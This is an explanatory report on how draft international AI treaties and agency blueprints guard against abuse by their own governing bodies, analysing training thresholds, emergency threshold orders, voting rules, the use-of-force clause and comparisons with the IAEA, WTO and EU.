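# Safeguards against abuse in draft AI treaties and blueprints for an international AI agency

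## What the published drafts are and what abuse by the governing body means

Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have published proposals for international limits on the most powerful AI systems. Some are draft treaties, written as numbered articles, that governments could in principle sign. Others are blueprints, which describe an institution's structure and powers without treaty language. Most would create a new international body to police the limits, and a few would have that body build advanced AI itself.

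An international AI agency needs the power to inspect data centres that hold commercial and military secrets, and to stop rich countries from doing things they want to do. How easily someone could misuse that power depends on the treaty's clauses about voting, staffing, funding and withdrawal.

### Why people want a limit on AI training

Developers build a modern AI system by running an automatic process that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well, but they cannot tell from the weights what the system will do in a new situation. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that companies are on course to build AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks before anyone knows how to keep it under control, and that human extinction is a plausible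 result. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, which is at the pessimistic end of the field, but others share the worry. In a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, which the paper cites, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Scher and colleagues also think a halt would appeal to people who don't fear extinction, since it would slow mass unemployment and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

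The argument for an international limit is that if only some countries pause, competitors elsewhere will catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but enforced the pause on nobody else, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. If these estimates are right, a limit has to reach every country, including those that never agreed to it. A secretariat with limited powers could serve a group of willing states, but a worldwide ban without exceptions needs inspectors and penalties. The proposals that take the danger most seriously therefore also tend to create the strongest bodies.

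### What a training threshold is

A training threshold is a limit on the number of computing operations that a developer may use to train one model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication. Engineers estimate the total for a language model with a rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of text fragments in the training data

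Training a model with 70 billion weights on 2.4 trillion fragments of text therefore takes about 10^24 FLOP, a one followed by 24 zeros.

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed that figure as a threshold in 2023, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of earlier plans that ends with a plan of its own. Scher and colleagues also chose it in 2025. They would prohibit all training above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller training runs unrestricted.

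Computing power appeals to treaty drafters because inspectors can look for it. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second in the usual number format. One such chip at full speed would take about 32 years to reach 10^24 FLOP, while a thousand at half speed would take a little over three weeks. Crossing that threshold in a reasonable time therefore requires many expensive chips, which only a few companies make. A limit on what a model can do would match the danger more closely but is harder to enforce. The campaign group PauseAI includes expected capabilities beyond those of GPT-4 in its threshold, but concedes that capabilities are hard to predict and that such a rule may be hard to enforce.

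The 10^24 FLOP limit is strict compared with existing law. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, ten times as much, and bans nothing at that level. Scher and colleagues list two freely downloadable models that already exceeded their proposed limit when they wrote, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. The agreement would allow existing models to stay in use but forbid anyone to train new ones on that scale.

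Training methods improve, so the same 10^24 FLOP produces a more capable model each year, and any fixed threshold that was safe when the treaty was signed may not stay safe. Someone has to be able to lower it later, probably quickly. It is sensible to give an agency this power, but it also lets the agency decide at short notice which companies in which countries may continue their work.

### The organs of an international agency

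Most international agencies have a similar structure. An assembly of all the members meets about once a year to approve the budget and general policy. A smaller board, here called the executive council, makes the main decisions between meetings. A permanent staff under a Director-General does the daily work, which in these proposals means tracking chips, inspecting sites and suggesting changes to technical rules. Some agencies also have a court or tribunal. Members usually fund the agency through assessed contributions, which are shares of the budget that they are legally bound to pay.

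*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which MIRI published alongside a book in September 2025, follows this pattern closely. It takes the three organs and their names from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the worldwide ban on chemical weapons.

Influence inside an agency rarely matches the formal hierarchy. The assembly has the highest formal authority but seldom meets. The council's small size lets it act quickly but also lets a few states control it. The staff have no vote, but they know what the inspectors found, and the council bases its decisions mostly on what they tell it.

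### The published texts

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) presents a short Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence. Miotti, who contributed to several of the proposals, published it in November 2023 while at the AI company Conjecture. Other writers often credit it to Miotti and Wasil together. This report calls it the 2023 compute-cap treaty. Its main provision would ban developing AI above an agreed amount of computing. Signatories would also prepare emergency plans, protect whistleblowers and open negotiations on an agency to enforce the ban. The treaty does not set up that agency.

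Two other proposals from 2023 fill the gap. Jason Hausenloy, Miotti and Claire Dennis designed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, as the only institution in the world allowed to build the most advanced AI. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, means AI that performs at human level across all kinds of mental work.) *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper from the same circle, would have MAGIC enforce the global cap as well. It proposes that a leading country, preferably the United States or the United Kingdom, cap training at home and then draft the international treaty. Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC) would set the limit lower, at 10^23 FLOP, and give the work above it to a Joint AI Safety Laboratory, which would also research how to make AI systems safe.

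In June 2024 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published a framework convention by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues. A framework convention is a treaty of general commitments that states later supplement with detailed protocols. This one also includes a joint laboratory, but the laboratory takes over work when the risk is judged to have passed a "tolerable" level, with no FLOP figure. *A Narrow Path*, a long policy plan by Miotti, Bilge and two co-authors for the campaign group ControlAI, followed in October 2024. It covers national laws, an international commission, a tribunal and a joint research body.

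*International Agreements on AI Safety* ends by recommending the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which dates from March 2025. The treaty would let developers train above the threshold, subject to audits, and would let a network of government AI safety institutes halt the work if the risk looked unacceptable. Christoph's International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO) is another design for a standing body.

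The two most detailed texts come from MIRI. The September 2025 MIRI draft accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft has more than a dozen numbered articles, each with commentary and precedents, and creates an International Superintelligence Agency open to all states. The November 2025 MIRI draft is the agreement by Scher and colleagues, with the full treaty text in an appendix. The United States and China are the first members of its executive council and can admit others. The drafters defend this arrangement on the grounds that these two countries matter most and that a small council can change the rules quickly.

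Oxford's blueprint for multinational AI development instead describes a joint project in which several countries pool their resources to build frontier AI. Such a project has the dangers of any agency with inspectors, and whoever runs it could also end up in control of the AI it builds.

These texts differ greatly in length and finish, so a gap means more in some than in others. If a blueprint of a few pages has no rule for dismissing the Director-General, its authors may not have reached the question. The 2023 compute-cap treaty can hardly contain voting rules for an agency that its signatories have yet to negotiate. A gap in either MIRI draft counts for more, because the drafters worked through the institution article by article. Even these gaps call for some caution, because the September text states that its drafters are not well versed in international law, expects several separate treaties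 in practice, and leaves many details to annexes that it only partly sketches.

A missing safeguard is probably most telling when the same draft grants the power it would limit. For example, a draft that lets inspectors into a data centre on short notice should also cover what they may take out of it.

### Abuse by the body

Abuse by the governing body means that its leaders, staff or dominant members use its powers for purposes the agreement does not allow. This differs from cheating by a member, such as training a forbidden model in a hidden data centre, which is the problem the drafts mainly exist to solve. Honest error is not abuse either. If an inspector wrongly concludes that a lawful site is breaking the rules, a decent appeals process should correct the mistake.

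Four cases cover most of the ground.

**A dominant member turns the body against its rivals.** Suppose a powerful state can count on most of the votes in the executive council. It repeatedly requests challenge inspections (short-notice visits to suspected sites) of a rival's data centres, each time on thin evidence. The rival's companies lose weeks of work, and the powerful state's companies pull ahead. Two dominant members could together do the same to everyone else.

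**The head exceeds the mandate.** A Director-General with emergency powers might use them when there is no emergency, for example to lower the threshold until it covers ordinary commercial models. The September 2025 MIRI draft lets the Director-General change thresholds alone for up to thirty days where delay would be a security risk. A Director-General could also withhold inspection results from the council or show them only to friendly governments.

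**Inspectors leak or spy.** An inspector might sell what they learn or pass it to their home country's intelligence service. This is a worse problem for AI than in the nuclear field, because a trained model's weights are a computer file, which is far easier to carry away than an enrichment plant's centrifuges. Anyone who has the file has the model. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes in a common format, which fits on a cheap portable drive.

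**The restrictions outlast the need for them.** The drafters justify a ban by pointing out that nobody can yet control very advanced AI. If researchers solve that problem, or show that some forbidden line of work was always harmless, the council might keep the restrictions anyway because its members profit from them or because its staff would lose their jobs without them. This could happen without anyone intending harm. Scher and colleagues think a halt could last for decades, so there may be plenty of time for it to happen.

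In all four cases the act itself may be legal. Outsiders can't see motives, so an inspection made for commercial advantage looks much like one made in good faith. A useful safeguard therefore has to work without proof of bad intent. The agreement might require written reasons for an inspection, a larger majority for repeated ones, or a judge who doesn't answer to the council.

Because this definition of abuse depends on what the agreement allows, drafters can narrow what counts as abuse by allowing more. If a treaty entitles two countries to run the council as they please, other members may find the results unfair, but much of what those two countries do will fall within the rules. The breadth of the governing body's powers matters at least as much as the checks on their use.

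Safeguards can also hinder enforcement, which is a serious objection for people who fear uncontrolled AI more than an abusive agency. A veto that protects innocent states from harassment also helps guilty ones avoid discovery. If a single secret training run could end in catastrophe, weeks of appeals before an inspection might be intolerable. How much delay is acceptable depends on how likely one thinks an AI catastrophe and abuse by the agency are, which no treaty clause can settle. Some safeguards have little downside on either view. For example, prosecuting inspectors who steal models doesn't slow the search for illegal ones.

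### Three organisations for comparison

No AI agency of this kind has a track record, so the evidence on which clauses work has to come from elsewhere.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, has promoted peaceful nuclear technology since 1957 and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, countries without nuclear weapons accept its inspections. Each country settles most of the detail in a separate agreement with the agency. A 35-member Board of Governors can report violations to the United Nations Security Council. The IAEA is the obvious comparison for a body that inspects secret and dangerous technology on its members' territory, and the September 2025 text borrows its board's decision procedures. But the IAEA has never had to enforce a ban that applies to every country. Five states kept their weapons under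 the treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside it and built their own, and North Korea left.

The World Trade Organization (WTO), in Geneva, has administered the main rules of world trade since 1995. All its members govern it, rather than a small board. Under its founding agreement, ministers from all the members meet at least once every two years, and a General Council of all the members meets in between. The WTO is relevant because rival powers with a lot of money at stake agreed to let outsiders rule on their disputes. It is also a warning because the United States blocked the appointment of new appeal judges until, in December 2019, too few remained to hear cases.

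The European Union (EU) has 27 member states, and its common laws apply directly inside each of them. The European Commission proposes and enforces those laws, national governments and an elected parliament adopt them, and a Court of Justice can strike down acts of the EU's own institutions. EU members have given up far more control than members of the IAEA or WTO, and in return they have built much stronger checks. The EU's treaties also allow a member's rights to be suspended and allow members to leave, as the United Kingdom did in 2020. The comparison is limited because EU members are neighbouring democracies with decades of shared institutions, unlike the United States and China.

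### Where things stand in late 2026

No international agency caps AI training or inspects data centres, and none of the published drafts is close to creating one. The law professor Magliveras (2026) found no discussion at the United Nations about producing a treaty to regulate AI. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a binding convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention does not limit training or create an inspectorate.

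The nearest thing to a new global body is China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). Eight more countries joined within weeks. The 37 countries listed in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but not the United States or any EU member.

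In August the organisation was still settling its leadership. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that by November the organisation had 38 founding members and China had become the first to approve the agreement, but preparations for full operation were still under way. The charter appears to be public, since SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, cites an entry for it on the diplomacy website Digital Watch. The charter provides for a Council to make decisions and a Secretariat to carry them out.

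WAICO differs from the institutions in the drafts. Its main functions are harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of post-Soviet states. These functions do not include inspections or limits on training, so inspectors who spy or a head who shuts down data centres are not a present concern. Domination by one member is a more realistic concern. Magliveras describes WAICO as a project devised and so far carried out by a single state, and thinks it could later produce binding rules on AI. SESEC leaves open whether members will have a real say or will simply adopt standards led by China.

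## Listing the powers a draft grants and the limits it sets

People can't recognise abuse of an agreement without knowing what it allows, and most drafts spread that information across different places in the text. In the November 2025 MIRI draft, for example, the rules on who may change the training threshold appear in three different articles and aren't quite consistent.

A table can list each power a draft grants in its own row, with columns for who holds it, what must happen before they may use it, what limits its use and who can undo it. Empty cells are usually the most interesting, because they show what the draft leaves unspecified.

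### The powers in the November 2025 MIRI draft

The table covers Articles III, IV and VIII of the agreement by Scher and colleagues. The technical body is its permanent staff.

| Power | Who holds it | What triggers it | What bounds it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the training thresholds | Technical body; in urgent cases, the Director-General alone | Need to implement the agreement; in urgent cases, a "security risk" from inaction | Urgent changes last 30 days; no limit on their size | Any council member, by veto |
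| Approve training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors, who must both agree; the technical body can also refuse for lack of access to data | A member reports a planned run | Inspectors check that the run uses permitted techniques; no deadline, and no grounds needed for refusal | Nobody named, apart from the general dispute process |
| Keep the list of permitted techniques | Technical body | None stated | No criteria for adding or removing a technique | Any council member, by veto |
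| Pause a run or a whole class of runs | Technical body | Monitoring shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors" | No maximum length | Technical body, once it deems the run safe; any council member, by veto |
| Define restricted research | A division of the technical body; in urgent cases, the Director-General alone | Changing conditions, new information or a request | Covers research that advances toward superintelligence or undermines verification, but the division can modify the definition | Any council member, by veto |
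| Grant exemptions from the limits | Technical body | The Director-General deems the activity safe | No upper limit on the size of the training run | Any council member, by veto |

Almost every row relies on the same check, the veto that Article III gives each council member over the technical body's decisions. This protects the United States and China well against staff who overreach, but other countries benefit only if one of those two takes their side. The veto also weakens enforcement, because a pause is one of the decisions it covers. If the technical body paused an American company's run because the model had started to behave dangerously, the United States could apparently veto the pause.

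The power to approve training runs lacks even this check. An American and a Chinese inspector must both be present at the site and approve the run in writing, and either can delay the decision or refuse without giving a reason. The September text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is more lenient and treats a run as approved if the agency does not respond within thirty days. The agency can extend that period as often as it likes, but members can appeal against excessive delay.

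The lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP also covers fairly small projects. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100 chips would reach it in about a week, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares a cluster of that size to what a well-funded university lab owns. A university in São Paulo would need inspectors from two foreign governments on site before it could start a week-long experiment. With so many requests from small projects, it would be hard to tell whether one had been refused for commercial advantage or was held up in an ordinary backlog.

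Exemptions are the least constrained power in the table. The technical body can permit training above 10^24 FLOP for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving cars and medicine, or for anything else the Director-General considers safe. It does not have to publish exemptions or treat similar applicants alike, so a Director-General could favour one country's companies without breaking any rule. The September text requires two thirds of the council to vote for an exemption, while under the November text an exemption stands unless a council member objects.

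The November text is more careful about research, however, restricting "only research that would materially advance toward ASI [artificial superintelligence] or undermine verification". The September text restricts any improvement in the capabilities or efficiency of frontier models, along with all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The November wording is precise enough for a court to apply, though there is no court to do so. But the same November article lets the technical body's research division modify the definition of restricted research, so the limit holds only as long as the division and the council want it to.

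The rules on changing thresholds show why it helps to list a draft's powers and limits in one place. Article III lets the technical body *propose* changes to technical definitions, which suggests that the council must approve them. Article XIV, on amendments, lets the technical body *make* such changes, subject to a veto. The difference matters when council members do nothing. If Article XIV governs, an ordinary change takes effect unless someone objects, while an emergency change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

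Some of the largest powers lie outside these three articles. Article VI lets the council cap the world's annual production of AI chips. Article VII's list of possible ways to monitor chips includes a remote switch that the council could use to disable them if it cannot verify compliance. Anyone checking a draft for potential abuse should therefore extend the table to every article, including those that appear to deal only with monitoring.

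### A thirty-day change to the threshold

Both MIRI drafts, in nearly identical words, allow the Director-General to lower the threshold for prohibited training from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP as a time-sensitive change. The new limit would bind every member at once.

For example, a South Korean company might have approval for a run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP on a thousand H100s working at half speed. The chips perform about 4.3 × 10^22 operations a day, so the run takes around nineteen days. If the order arrives on day ten, the run will already have used more than four times the new limit. Neither text exempts runs in progress, so South Korea would have to halt the run, which could resume only with the agency's approval.

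Whether a tenfold cut could be justified depends on how fast training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. To hold the permitted level of capability constant, the threshold would have to fall at the same rate:

threshold after t years = 10^24 ÷ 3^t

This reaches 10^23 after about 2.1 years. Ordinary progress therefore gives the council plenty of time to lower the limit by the normal route, so an emergency order would make sense only after a sudden leap. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was such a leap, and accounts for a 7.2-fold saving on its own in the same research. A tenfold emergency cut would be reasonable after a somewhat larger discovery and suspicious without one. Yet neither draft requires the Director-General to tell the council what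 the discovery was. Publishing it would help others use it, which is a good reason to keep it from the public but not from the council.

After thirty days, the order needs the council's approval to stay in force. Under the September text, the council first seeks consensus. If it reaches none within 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting can keep the order in force. The November text requires consensus, so either the United States or China can block approval and let the order lapse.

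It is harder to say which rule is safer. The September rule lets a majority impose a lower limit on a country that objects, which is what a dominant group would want to do to a rival. The November rule prevents this for the two countries on the council, but it lets either of them end a justified emergency measure because its own companies are losing money. Under the November rule, once both countries have confirmed a lower threshold, either can also veto a later increase, so a restriction could easily outlast the danger that led to it.

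It is also unclear whether a member of the November council can veto the order during the thirty days. The general veto covers all decisions of the technical body, so a member might be able to use it on the first day, but the emergency clause mentions the veto only for the period after the thirty days. The two governments would probably discover in the middle of an emergency that they read the clause differently.

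Neither draft prohibits the Director-General from reissuing an order that has lapsed. On day thirty-one, the Director-General could sign the same order again, or change the limit to 1.1 × 10^23 and issue it as a new order. Twelve such orders would cover almost a year. The council could respond by dismissing the Director-General, but in both drafts this takes more votes than rejecting an order.

Brazil had this problem with a very similar rule. Its 1988 constitution let the president issue provisional measures with the force of law, which lapsed after thirty days unless Congress adopted them. Presidents responded by reissuing them. Reissuing kept the measure that established the country's present currency in force for about a year, until Congress made it law in 1995. A constitutional amendment in 2001 let such measures last sixty days, with one extension, and barred presidents from reissuing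 a rejected or lapsed measure in the same legislative session.

An AI treaty could copy the Brazilian ban, but if one council member blocks a justified order for selfish reasons, reissuing it may be the only way to keep a dangerous run from starting. A reasonable compromise would take only a sentence or two of treaty text. It would let the Director-General reissue a lapsed order only on new evidence, and would limit how far any emergency order can move the threshold.

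### Article XII and the use of force by individual states

The most dangerous power in the MIRI drafts belongs to individual members, not the agency. Article XII, almost the same in both texts, lets any single member take Protective Actions against a country or other actor trying to build superintelligence. These actions range from cyberattacks and chip seizures to military strikes on data centres. The target may be another member or a country that never signed.

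The article requires the acting state to have credible evidence that the target is pursuing superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort after measures such as sanctions. The state must publish a statement of the action's purpose, its targets and when it will end. It must limit harm to civilians where practical, and it may not use the action as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the forbidden activity has ceased, once the target has verifiably given up or destroyed the relevant chips, or once the acting state itself decides that the threat has passed.

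These are real limits, and the ban on annexation in particular is clear enough to apply. Most of the others depend on words the draft leaves undefined:

- No standard of proof gives "credible evidence" a meaning, and the state that wants to attack judges the evidence itself. It needs no permission from the council, which reviews the action only afterwards.
- Sanctions and diplomacy need not come first in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". Article XII itself justifies pre-emptive action by the speed of the threat, so this exception could cover most cases.
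- The public statement can wait until "security permits", with no final date.
- The agreement doesn't settle which organ issues the coalition's certificate. If the technical body does, the United States and China could each veto a certificate that would end their own operation.

The definitions in Article II widen the power further. Anyone who develops AI without authorisation and beyond the limits of Article IV is presumed to be aiming at superintelligence. A state contemplating a strike therefore has to show only that a hidden project broke the training rules, not that it was meant to produce superintelligence. Since the Director-General can change those rules overnight, a threshold order can also change who is exposed to attack. The requirements of necessity and proportionality would still apply, and a small violation should not satisfy them, but the attacking state also judges whether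 they are met.

The drafts rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which refers to an armed attack that "occurs". Many governments accept that a state may also strike first when an attack is imminent, though others dispute this. Article XII goes further, because the imminent event can be the start of a forbidden AI project rather than an attack. A treaty cannot authorise force that the Charter prohibits, because obligations under the Charter prevail over those in other agreements. It also cannot take away the rights of countries that did not sign it.

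Scher and colleagues reasonably argue that states already attack programmes they fear, as Israel and the United States did when they bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and that no treaty can stop a government that thinks its survival is at stake. They say an explicit clause warns potential violators and makes it possible to set conditions on attacks. This is a good argument for writing down limits on force, but a weaker one for the paragraph that forbids other members to retaliate, or even to impose sanctions, when a Protective Action meets the conditions. That paragraph gives an attacker protection it doesn't have today, which makes the vagueness of the conditions matter much more.

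### Designs that grant less

A draft can also limit abuse by giving the central body fewer powers. For example, an agency cannot misuse the power to order a pause if the draft never grants it. Three designs use this approach, and each gives up some enforcement.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, an approach known as jurisdictional certification, but would not license companies or approve individual projects. Each national government would license its own developers under international standards, and the organisation would check whether that government's oversight was good enough. The paper leaves penalties to states, which could ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries. According to the summary in *International Agreements on AI Safety*,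 a country would have to restrict its trade in AI products with uncertified countries to be certified itself.

The main power the organisation could abuse is certification. A hostile majority might refuse to certify a rival country and so shut its companies out of foreign markets. But the majority could not halt a particular training run or choose which laboratory gets an exemption. A refusal would also be public, and other governments could decline to follow it.

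The design's drawbacks are slow enforcement and limited reach. Losing a certificate hurts a country over months or years as its exports fall, while a forbidden training run may take weeks. A country with a large home market might accept the loss, and the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, are the best placed to do so. The design also covers only civilian AI, so a military laboratory could train any model without affecting its country's certificate.

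The Conditional AI Safety Treaty from *International Agreements on AI Safety* relies instead on national AI safety institutes, such as those in Britain, Japan and the United States. These government bodies test advanced models, and they would also set the training threshold. Private auditors would check the developers' security and management. The treaty would not create a joint laboratory with special rights to train models above the threshold, which removes one obvious reason to try to take control of the system.

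Filling in the table for this treaty shows a contradiction between the paper's abstract and its detailed recommendations. The abstract gives the institutes "authority to pause development if risks are unacceptable". In the recommendations, the institutes only determine that a risk is unacceptable, and the member states must then make sure that development stops. The second version is much weaker but probably the realistic one, since a British institute has no means of shutting down a data centre in Texas.

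National institutes are less likely than a single agency to be used by a group of countries against another, but more likely to be lenient with their own countries' companies. The paper notes that institutes may get the deepest access only to models built in their own jurisdiction, so other institutes would have to trust their results. It proposes no rule for cases where two institutes disagree. Testing can't settle such disputes either, because current tests cannot show that a model is safe. An American institute could approve a model that a Chinese one would have stopped, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had done so honestly.

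Under reciprocal verification, countries inspect each other without an agency. The START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) cut their long-range nuclear weapons, worked this way. The treaties themselves set the limits, so no Director-General could change one overnight, and a joint commission of the two governments handled practical problems. The method could also handle many inspections, with hundreds in the first few years of START I, which the two countries signed in 1991.

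This arrangement protects its two members well, since each can answer harassment in kind, but it lasts only as long as both want it. Under New START, the last of the series, each side could make up to eighteen inspections a year. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, there was no independent inspectorate to continue the inspections, and the treaty expired in February 2026. An AI version would also fail to bind third countries, and the two rivals would have to agree on every change to a threshold while training methods kept improving by a factor of three each year.

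The November draft borrows from this model. The United States and China each run their own verification, and the technical body must share everything it learns with both. But the draft adds this to a strong agency, so other members are subject to the powers of both the technical body and two foreign governments.

### Limits on powers in the EU and the IAEA

The EU gives its institutions far more power than the certification scheme would give its organisation, and limits them mainly by law. Under the principle of conferral, the EU may use only the powers its members have given it in the treaties. The Court of Justice enforces this. In 2000, in a case brought by Germany, it annulled a directive that banned most tobacco advertising. The directive relied on the EU's power to improve the common market, but parts of the ban, such as the one on posters, did nothing for trade between countries. Critics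 think the Court usually reads the EU's powers too generously. Even so, a body that can lose such a case has a reason to stay within its mandate. The MIRI drafts also list powers, but no judge can annul an act that goes beyond the list.

EU law also limits the powers that institutions may delegate to agencies. The rule comes from *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), in which an Italian steel company challenged the charges it had to pay under a subsidy scheme for scrap metal. The High Authority was the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, and had left two private bodies to run the scheme. The Court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if someone can review their use against objective criteria, but not a wide discretion that amounts to making policy.

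The modern version of this test comes from a case about a power much like the thirty-day order. In an emergency, the European Securities and Markets Authority may ban short selling, a way of betting that a share price will fall. Britain argued that this gave the agency too much discretion, but in 2014 the Court disagreed, pointing to the conditions in the law. There must be a threat to the markets or to financial stability with effects across borders, and national regulators must have failed to deal with it adequately. The agency must consult another EU body first, and the ban expires after three months unless renewed.

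Even the EU allows repeated emergency measures, since the agency can renew a ban, but each renewal has to meet the same conditions and the people affected can go to court. The Director-General in the MIRI drafts needs only a "security risk", which the texts do not define, and consults nobody. The power to change a threshold might pass the *Meroni* test if the treaty added conditions like those that saved the short-selling power. The research division's power to modify the definition of restricted research would probably fail, because deciding what science to forbid is very close to making policy. The comparison isn't exact, since *Meroni* concerns powers that one institution passes to another and a treaty can grant an agency powers directly, but the test still helps show whether a clause gives its holder too much discretion.

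The IAEA's mandate is narrower. Its Statute sets out its functions and requires it to respect "the sovereign rights of States". The agency applies safeguards to projects it assists, or where states have requested or agreed to them. Under the standard agreement for countries without nuclear weapons, it may use safeguards only to verify that nuclear material isn't going into weapons. It cannot forbid a line of research in physics, and it has no general power to shut down a reactor. If it finds a violation, it can demand a remedy, withdraw its assistance and report the violation to the Security Council.

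This gives a hostile majority or an ambitious Director-General much less power than either MIRI draft would. The drawback became clear in Iraq. Until 1991, inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared, while Iraq ran a large secret weapons programme, partly at the same site. In 1997 the IAEA's board responded with a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but each country decides whether to accept it. Under the MIRI drafts, the agency could tighten monitoring methods and extend the list of forbidden research without the consent of the country concerned.

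## Checking who sits on the board and how votes are counted

Once a country has given up the right to refuse new restrictions, its protection depends on who votes on them. Two numbers describe most of a voting rule: the smallest group of members that can push a decision through, and the smallest group that can stop it. On a board of n members where a decision needs k votes,

smallest group that can block = n − k + 1

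If a board of fifteen needs eight votes to act, any eight members can block a decision. If it needs ten votes, any six can, and if it needs unanimity, any one can. Requiring more votes makes it harder to turn the board against a member, but it also lets a smaller group stop the board from acting.

In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compared several arms control agreements but left it to future research to determine how an AI agency should balance global representation against the interests of the leading AI countries. A year later, the two MIRI drafts took nearly opposite approaches to this question.

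### Fifteen seats and no veto

The September text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, gives every party one vote in a Conference of the Parties. The conference handles policy and the budget, and elects ten of the fifteen members of the executive council. The other five seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council: the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France. Elected members serve two-year terms, and five of their seats are up for election each year. Every council member has one vote and none has a veto. Appointing or recalling the Director-General requires a two-thirds vote, as does granting an exemption from the training limits. Nearly everything else requires a majority.

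The draft sets a quorum for the conference (a majority of the parties) but no voting threshold. If the treaty had 191 parties, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 96 of them could hold a valid meeting. If a simple majority of those present were enough to make decisions, 49 countries could set policy for everyone, even if none of them had a large data centre.

The council's voting rule is also incomplete. A quorum is two thirds, or ten members, but the paragraph on council decisions requires only "a majority" and does not specify whether that means a majority of the members present or of all fifteen. Other passages are inconsistent. The paragraph on emergency changes counts members "present and voting", while the drafters' notes on the same changes refer to "a simple majority of Executive Council members". The article on challenge inspections requires a majority of the council.

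The table gives figures for both readings, assuming that everyone who attends votes yes or no. The last column shows the number of members who attend and vote against.

| Decision | Members attending | Majority counted among | Votes needed to act | Votes needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15 | Either | 8 | 8 |
| Ordinary | 10 | Those present | 6 | 5 |
| Ordinary | 10 | All fifteen | 8 | 3 |
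| Appoint or recall the head | 15 | Either | 10 | 6 |
| Appoint or recall the head | 10 | Those present | 7 | 4 |
| Appoint or recall the head | 10 | All fifteen | 10 | 1 |

The drafters probably had the lower figures in mind, because they state that their voting procedures follow the IAEA's, which count only members present and voting and so exclude abstentions. If ten members attended and four abstained, four countries could outvote the other two and keep an emergency cut in the training threshold in force for the whole world.

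Members can sometimes block a decision by staying away when they couldn't by voting against it. If all fifteen members attend, six opponents lose an ordinary vote by nine to six, but if those six stay away, the council has no quorum and can't decide anything. A boycott by only five makes it easier to pass a decision, because the remaining ten can still meet and may need only six votes instead of eight. The five permanent members therefore couldn't block anything on their own, even if they all agreed, and would need an elected member to join their boycott. The ten elected members make a quorum by themselves and have the two thirds needed to dismiss the Director-General.

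The drafters leave the regional split of the elected seats to an annex they have not written out. If the annex copied the Security Council, Africa and Asia would get five seats, Latin America and the Caribbean two, Western Europe and its partners two, and Eastern Europe one. The United States, Britain and France might then often have the support of the two Western members and the Eastern European one. Those six votes would be enough at a thinly attended meeting if "majority" means a majority of those attending, but two short if it means a majority of the whole board. China, Russia and all five African and Asian members would have seven votes, one short of a majority at full attendance. Real regional groups vote together much less reliably than this, but with margins so small, a powerful country would have good reason to put pressure on one or two elected members.

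A sentence requiring at least eight votes in favour would remove the ambiguity and the advantage of a small meeting. It should be added before anyone signs, because Article XIV allows changes to voting procedures only by formal amendment, which a single party can defeat.

### A council of two

The November draft's council has only two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus, so both must agree before it can act and either can block a decision. There is no conference of all member countries, so if 191 countries joined, 189 would have no vote on the council, the budget or the choice of Director-General.

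The council may invite other parties to its discussions and give them sensitive information for that purpose. They can't vote, and because the council chooses whom to invite, it could invite only countries that agree with it.

Scher and colleagues justify a small council by its speed and by "underlying geopolitical realities", since neither country would join an agreement that went against its security interests. They expect the council to grow to include other states with significant power or leverage over AI development, and leave its eventual membership to negotiation.

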